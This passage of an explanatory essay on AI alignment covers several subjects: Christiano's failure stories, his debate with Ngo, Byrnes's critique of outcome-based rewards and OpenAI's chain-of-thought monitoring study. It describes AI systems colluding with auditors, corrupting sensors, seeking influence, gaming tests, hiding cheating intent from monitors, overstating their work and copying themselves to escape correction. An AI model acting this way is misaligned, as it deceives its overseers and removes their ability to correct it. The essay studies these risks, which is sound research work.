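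People will notice some of these failures and improve the measures. Christiano worries that this repair work will become too complicated for people, who will then hand it to systems also chosen by measured results. In this scenario, which he calls "going out with a whimper", people may really be getting richer for a while, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

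Christiano's other scenario involves systems that seek influence. Such a system would do well in training because good performance is a way to gain influence, so developers could select it without knowing its goal. In the fertiliser plant, this would be a controller that keeps the reading high in order to stay in charge. Christiano doesn't claim to know how often training would produce such systems, but once they exist, rewarding good behaviour may only make behaving well the best way for them to gain influence.

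### More sensors and more audits

An obvious response is to add instruments. Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* imagines a society that adds them competently. Machines run factories and give investment advice in ways people no longer understand, so people judge them by results. In early failures, a factory colludes with its auditors to produce an excellent quarterly report that doesn't correspond to any revenue, and a financial adviser invests a client's money in a fraud.

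People fix these problems. They penalise systems when an audit later turns out to be wrong, so a system does better by avoiding anything people will eventually recognise as fraud. They audit the auditors and install so many cameras that interference with one would be recorded by a hundred others. This works for years, and people are healthier, happier and safer by every measure they have.

But machines also build and run the new sensors and audits. Each improvement trains the whole system to prevent reports of trouble, which it does at first mostly by preventing trouble. Eventually people can't tell whether a factory makes widgets or weapons except by asking another machine. When people investigate a warning, some AI auditors find nothing, while more sceptical ones always find a danger they can't demonstrate. In the end, the machines corrupt the instruments so completely that no report shows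 it.

Adding a hundred more cameras doesn't help if the same machines build and maintain them all. According to the story, people can only really improve the sensors by thinking of problems the existing ones would miss, and this has become too slow.

In Christiano's story, alignment is harder, society is more competent and the outcome is worse than he expects. He places the story around the 10th to 20th percentile of his expectations in each of these respects. If they were independent, the combination would have a probability below 1%. He also expects people to have more time to solve the problem than they have in the story.

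In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman, another researcher, asked Christiano why systems wouldn't corrupt the cameras much earlier. Christiano had written that controlling what reaches a sensor can be much easier than making the world good. He answered that most plausible routes to corrupting sensors pass through intermediate stages, where a weaker AI could notice the signs and the developers could penalise them. He expects this defence to fail eventually, but quite late.

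The agents that faked records during the Hugging Face attack fit his answer fairly well, because investigators found the fakes. But the case isn't evidence of how many attempts went undiscovered. Penalizing the discovered ones would also be a form of selection, and it might not reduce the undiscovered kind.

### Ngo's doubts and Christiano's replies

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, found the whimper scenario unconvincing. He read it as a claim about narrow AI tools without goals of their own, and thought such a surprising claim needed much more evidence. He argued that new technology usually does more good than harm, and that people tend to restrict the uses that hurt them, especially if the harm is unprecedented.

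Ngo also doubted that a narrow tool could do what the scenario requires. Police software that hides the true level of crime would have to defeat surveys, journalists and political opponents, which seems to require general reasoning. But a system with general reasoning should be easier to train on vague goals, just as people can follow vague instructions. He also saw little pressure on institutions to give up control. Large technology companies have huge cash reserves, and voters don't study laws closely enough to force politicians to optimise for votes.

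Christiano replied that the systems in his scenario understand the world well, and that he had never meant narrow tools. People are the ones working by trial and error, because they choose systems by results without understanding them. Ngo later removed the argument from one version of his essay, noting that Christiano had not intended it to be about narrow, non-agentic AI. He also told Christiano that he was much more sympathetic to the argument as he now understood it.

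They still disagreed about feedback loops, the time it takes for a result to come back and change the system. Ngo pointed out that developers can't train a system through millions of attempts at a task that takes a year, so they will train it on short tasks and hope that its abilities carry over. He saw no reason why such a system would favour measurable goals on long tasks, because reducing reported crime over 100 minutes has almost nothing in common with reducing it over ten years. He thought the system was more likely to learn something general, such as following instructions.

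Christiano thought the gap between short and long tasks was smaller than it looks. Going from one second to one month multiplies the length of a task by about 2.6 million, while going from one month to two years multiplies it by only 24. If training works for tasks of up to a month, extending it to two-year tasks may be a relatively small step.

He also questioned what the system would learn. "Follow the instruction" and "do what the person giving the instruction would rate highly" call for the same behaviour in nearly all training cases. Ngo thought the first rule was the more natural one to learn, because the system receives instructions directly and may have learned nothing about ratings early in training. Christiano thought the second was at least as likely, because it scores higher whenever people can be misled. Christiano put the chance of a good result, if people really try, somewhere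 between 25% and 75%.

It is hard to tell from outcomes whether a system is following the instruction or trying to please the rater. Both kinds of system will produce good results while the results are being observed, so more measurements of the same kind won't distinguish them. An experimenter needs a case where the two aims lead to different actions, and a way to find out which action the system took.

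### Replacing ratings with measured consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton describe how developers could reward agents with measured signals instead of human ratings. An agent helping a user with her fitness might have a reward based on her heart rate, sleep and daily steps. If she wants to learn Spanish, the reward could be her exam results.

They propose that a neural network select and combine signals to suit the user's goal, instead of using one fixed signal, and that the user's satisfaction adjust the combination over time. Silver has said that if an agent started making too many paperclips and people became distressed, their distress would lead it to change course. He added that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that making such a system safe needs an enormous amount of research.

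Their proposal addresses a weakness of ratings, because eloquence can earn a chatbot a good rating but doesn't improve a Spanish exam result, at least if the examiner is honest. Judging a chatbot by measured consequences may therefore miss fewer errors than judging it by human approval.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement learning systems, thinks the plan would fail. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he accepts that such agents may become very powerful, but argues that nobody knows how to write a reward that makes them care about people. He separates two ways for training to go wrong:

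- In *specification gaming*, the reward favours something its designers didn't want. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an AI collected points by spinning in circles while on fire instead of following the course.
- In *goal misgeneralization*, the system learns a goal that matches the reward in training but differs from it in new situations.

The fitness agent could fail even with an accurate step counter. It would score well if it forced its user to exercise against her will, even though steps are only part of what she wants. The counter can also miscount her steps. Better instruments can fix only the miscounting, because even a correct step count doesn't measure how good her life is.

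Byrnes doesn't think user feedback solves this. If satisfaction is part of the reward, the agent gains by getting signs of satisfaction, whatever the user feels. He also doesn't think it helps to choose flexibly among a hundred signals if every available combination would lead a sufficiently capable agent to do something terrible.

Developers can correct today's failures by changing the reward and trying again, as they could with the boat. Byrnes expects this to keep working, and to keep making money, until a system can foresee its developers' corrections and plan around them. Penalizing the system afterwards would be too late for some plans, such as copying itself elsewhere.

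Byrnes makes a strong case that Silver and Sutton haven't solved the problem, but a weaker one that a powerful agent of this type would almost certainly only pretend to be kind. A loophole in a reward doesn't show that training will lead a system to pursue it, and Christiano's range of 25% to 75% allows a substantial chance of a good result. No one has built such agents, and Byrnes doesn't think today's language models are like them.

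He was probably too optimistic about near-term problems. In a comment on the post, he suggested that dishonesty in OpenAI's o3 model came from a minor fault in training that companies would fix very soon without new ideas. More than a year later, the agents that Smyth and colleagues tested still overstated how much they had reviewed.

### Using an outcome to check a system and to train it

The same laboratory test can check a fertiliser plant or train the system that runs it, but it becomes less informative as a check once it is part of the training. In the software company, the dashboard missed 20 of 100 faults. After honest repairs, 28 faults remained, and the dashboard missed 20 of them. P(check wrong | AI wrong) had risen from 0.20 to 0.71, although nobody had changed the dashboard. A check that was independent at the start may no longer meet the definition of independence after training,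 because the errors that remain are mostly the ones it can't detect.

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI observed a similar loss in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a model on programming tasks and rewarded it when automated tests passed, a measured result that needs no human approval. The model sometimes found ways to pass the tests without doing the work. It often revealed this intention in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it acts. A weaker model that read this reasoning detected the cheating much better than one that saw only the actions.

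The check had worked well, and the team then made the weaker model's verdicts part of the reward. A little of this training improved behaviour, but with too much, the model still cheated at a significant rate. Its written reasoning no longer showed the intention to cheat, so the check stopped working well.

This is one company's experiment, and the check relied on text that the trained model wrote. A laboratory's nitrogen measurement should be harder to distort, so it would probably remain a useful check for longer. But the automated tests were closer to a physical outcome than the written reasoning was, and training on those tests produced the cheating.

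Ngo's exchange with Christiano suggests a partial remedy. Ngo distinguished the feedback developers can practically collect for training from the more resource-intensive feedback people use to judge a system after release. Whole academic fields, for example, might spend years studying the effects of one powerful system. If nobody trains the system on their findings, he argued, it has had little opportunity to become good at misleading those researchers. One participant guessed that developers could put 1,000 to 10,000 times as many resources into a check they run only once.

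Christiano agreed that the distinction is useful but expected the gap to narrow. He argued that developers want systems that do well on outcomes that are slow to measure, so they will train for them, and he thought it realistic to collect 10,000 past examples of one-year plans to train on. Deciding which system to keep in service is also a form of selection. Ngo replied that selection by slow results is very weak because it happens so rarely. The fertiliser figures partly support him, since choosing between two versions adds about 1 tonne of overstatement, compared with 6.9 tonnes for choosing among 10,000.

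When its reserved test finds a fault, the company can respond in two ways. Suppose the laboratory reports that the fertiliser is wet. An engineer can trace the water to the cool drier, repair the temperature control and leave the laboratory's results out of the training. Alternatively, the company can add the results to the reward and retrain the system until they improve. Retraining is quicker and doesn't require anyone to understand the drier, but the system is then trained on the laboratory test as well as the meter. To find out whether the retrained system makes good fertiliser, the company would need a measurement it hasn't used in training, such as the yield from a farmer's field.
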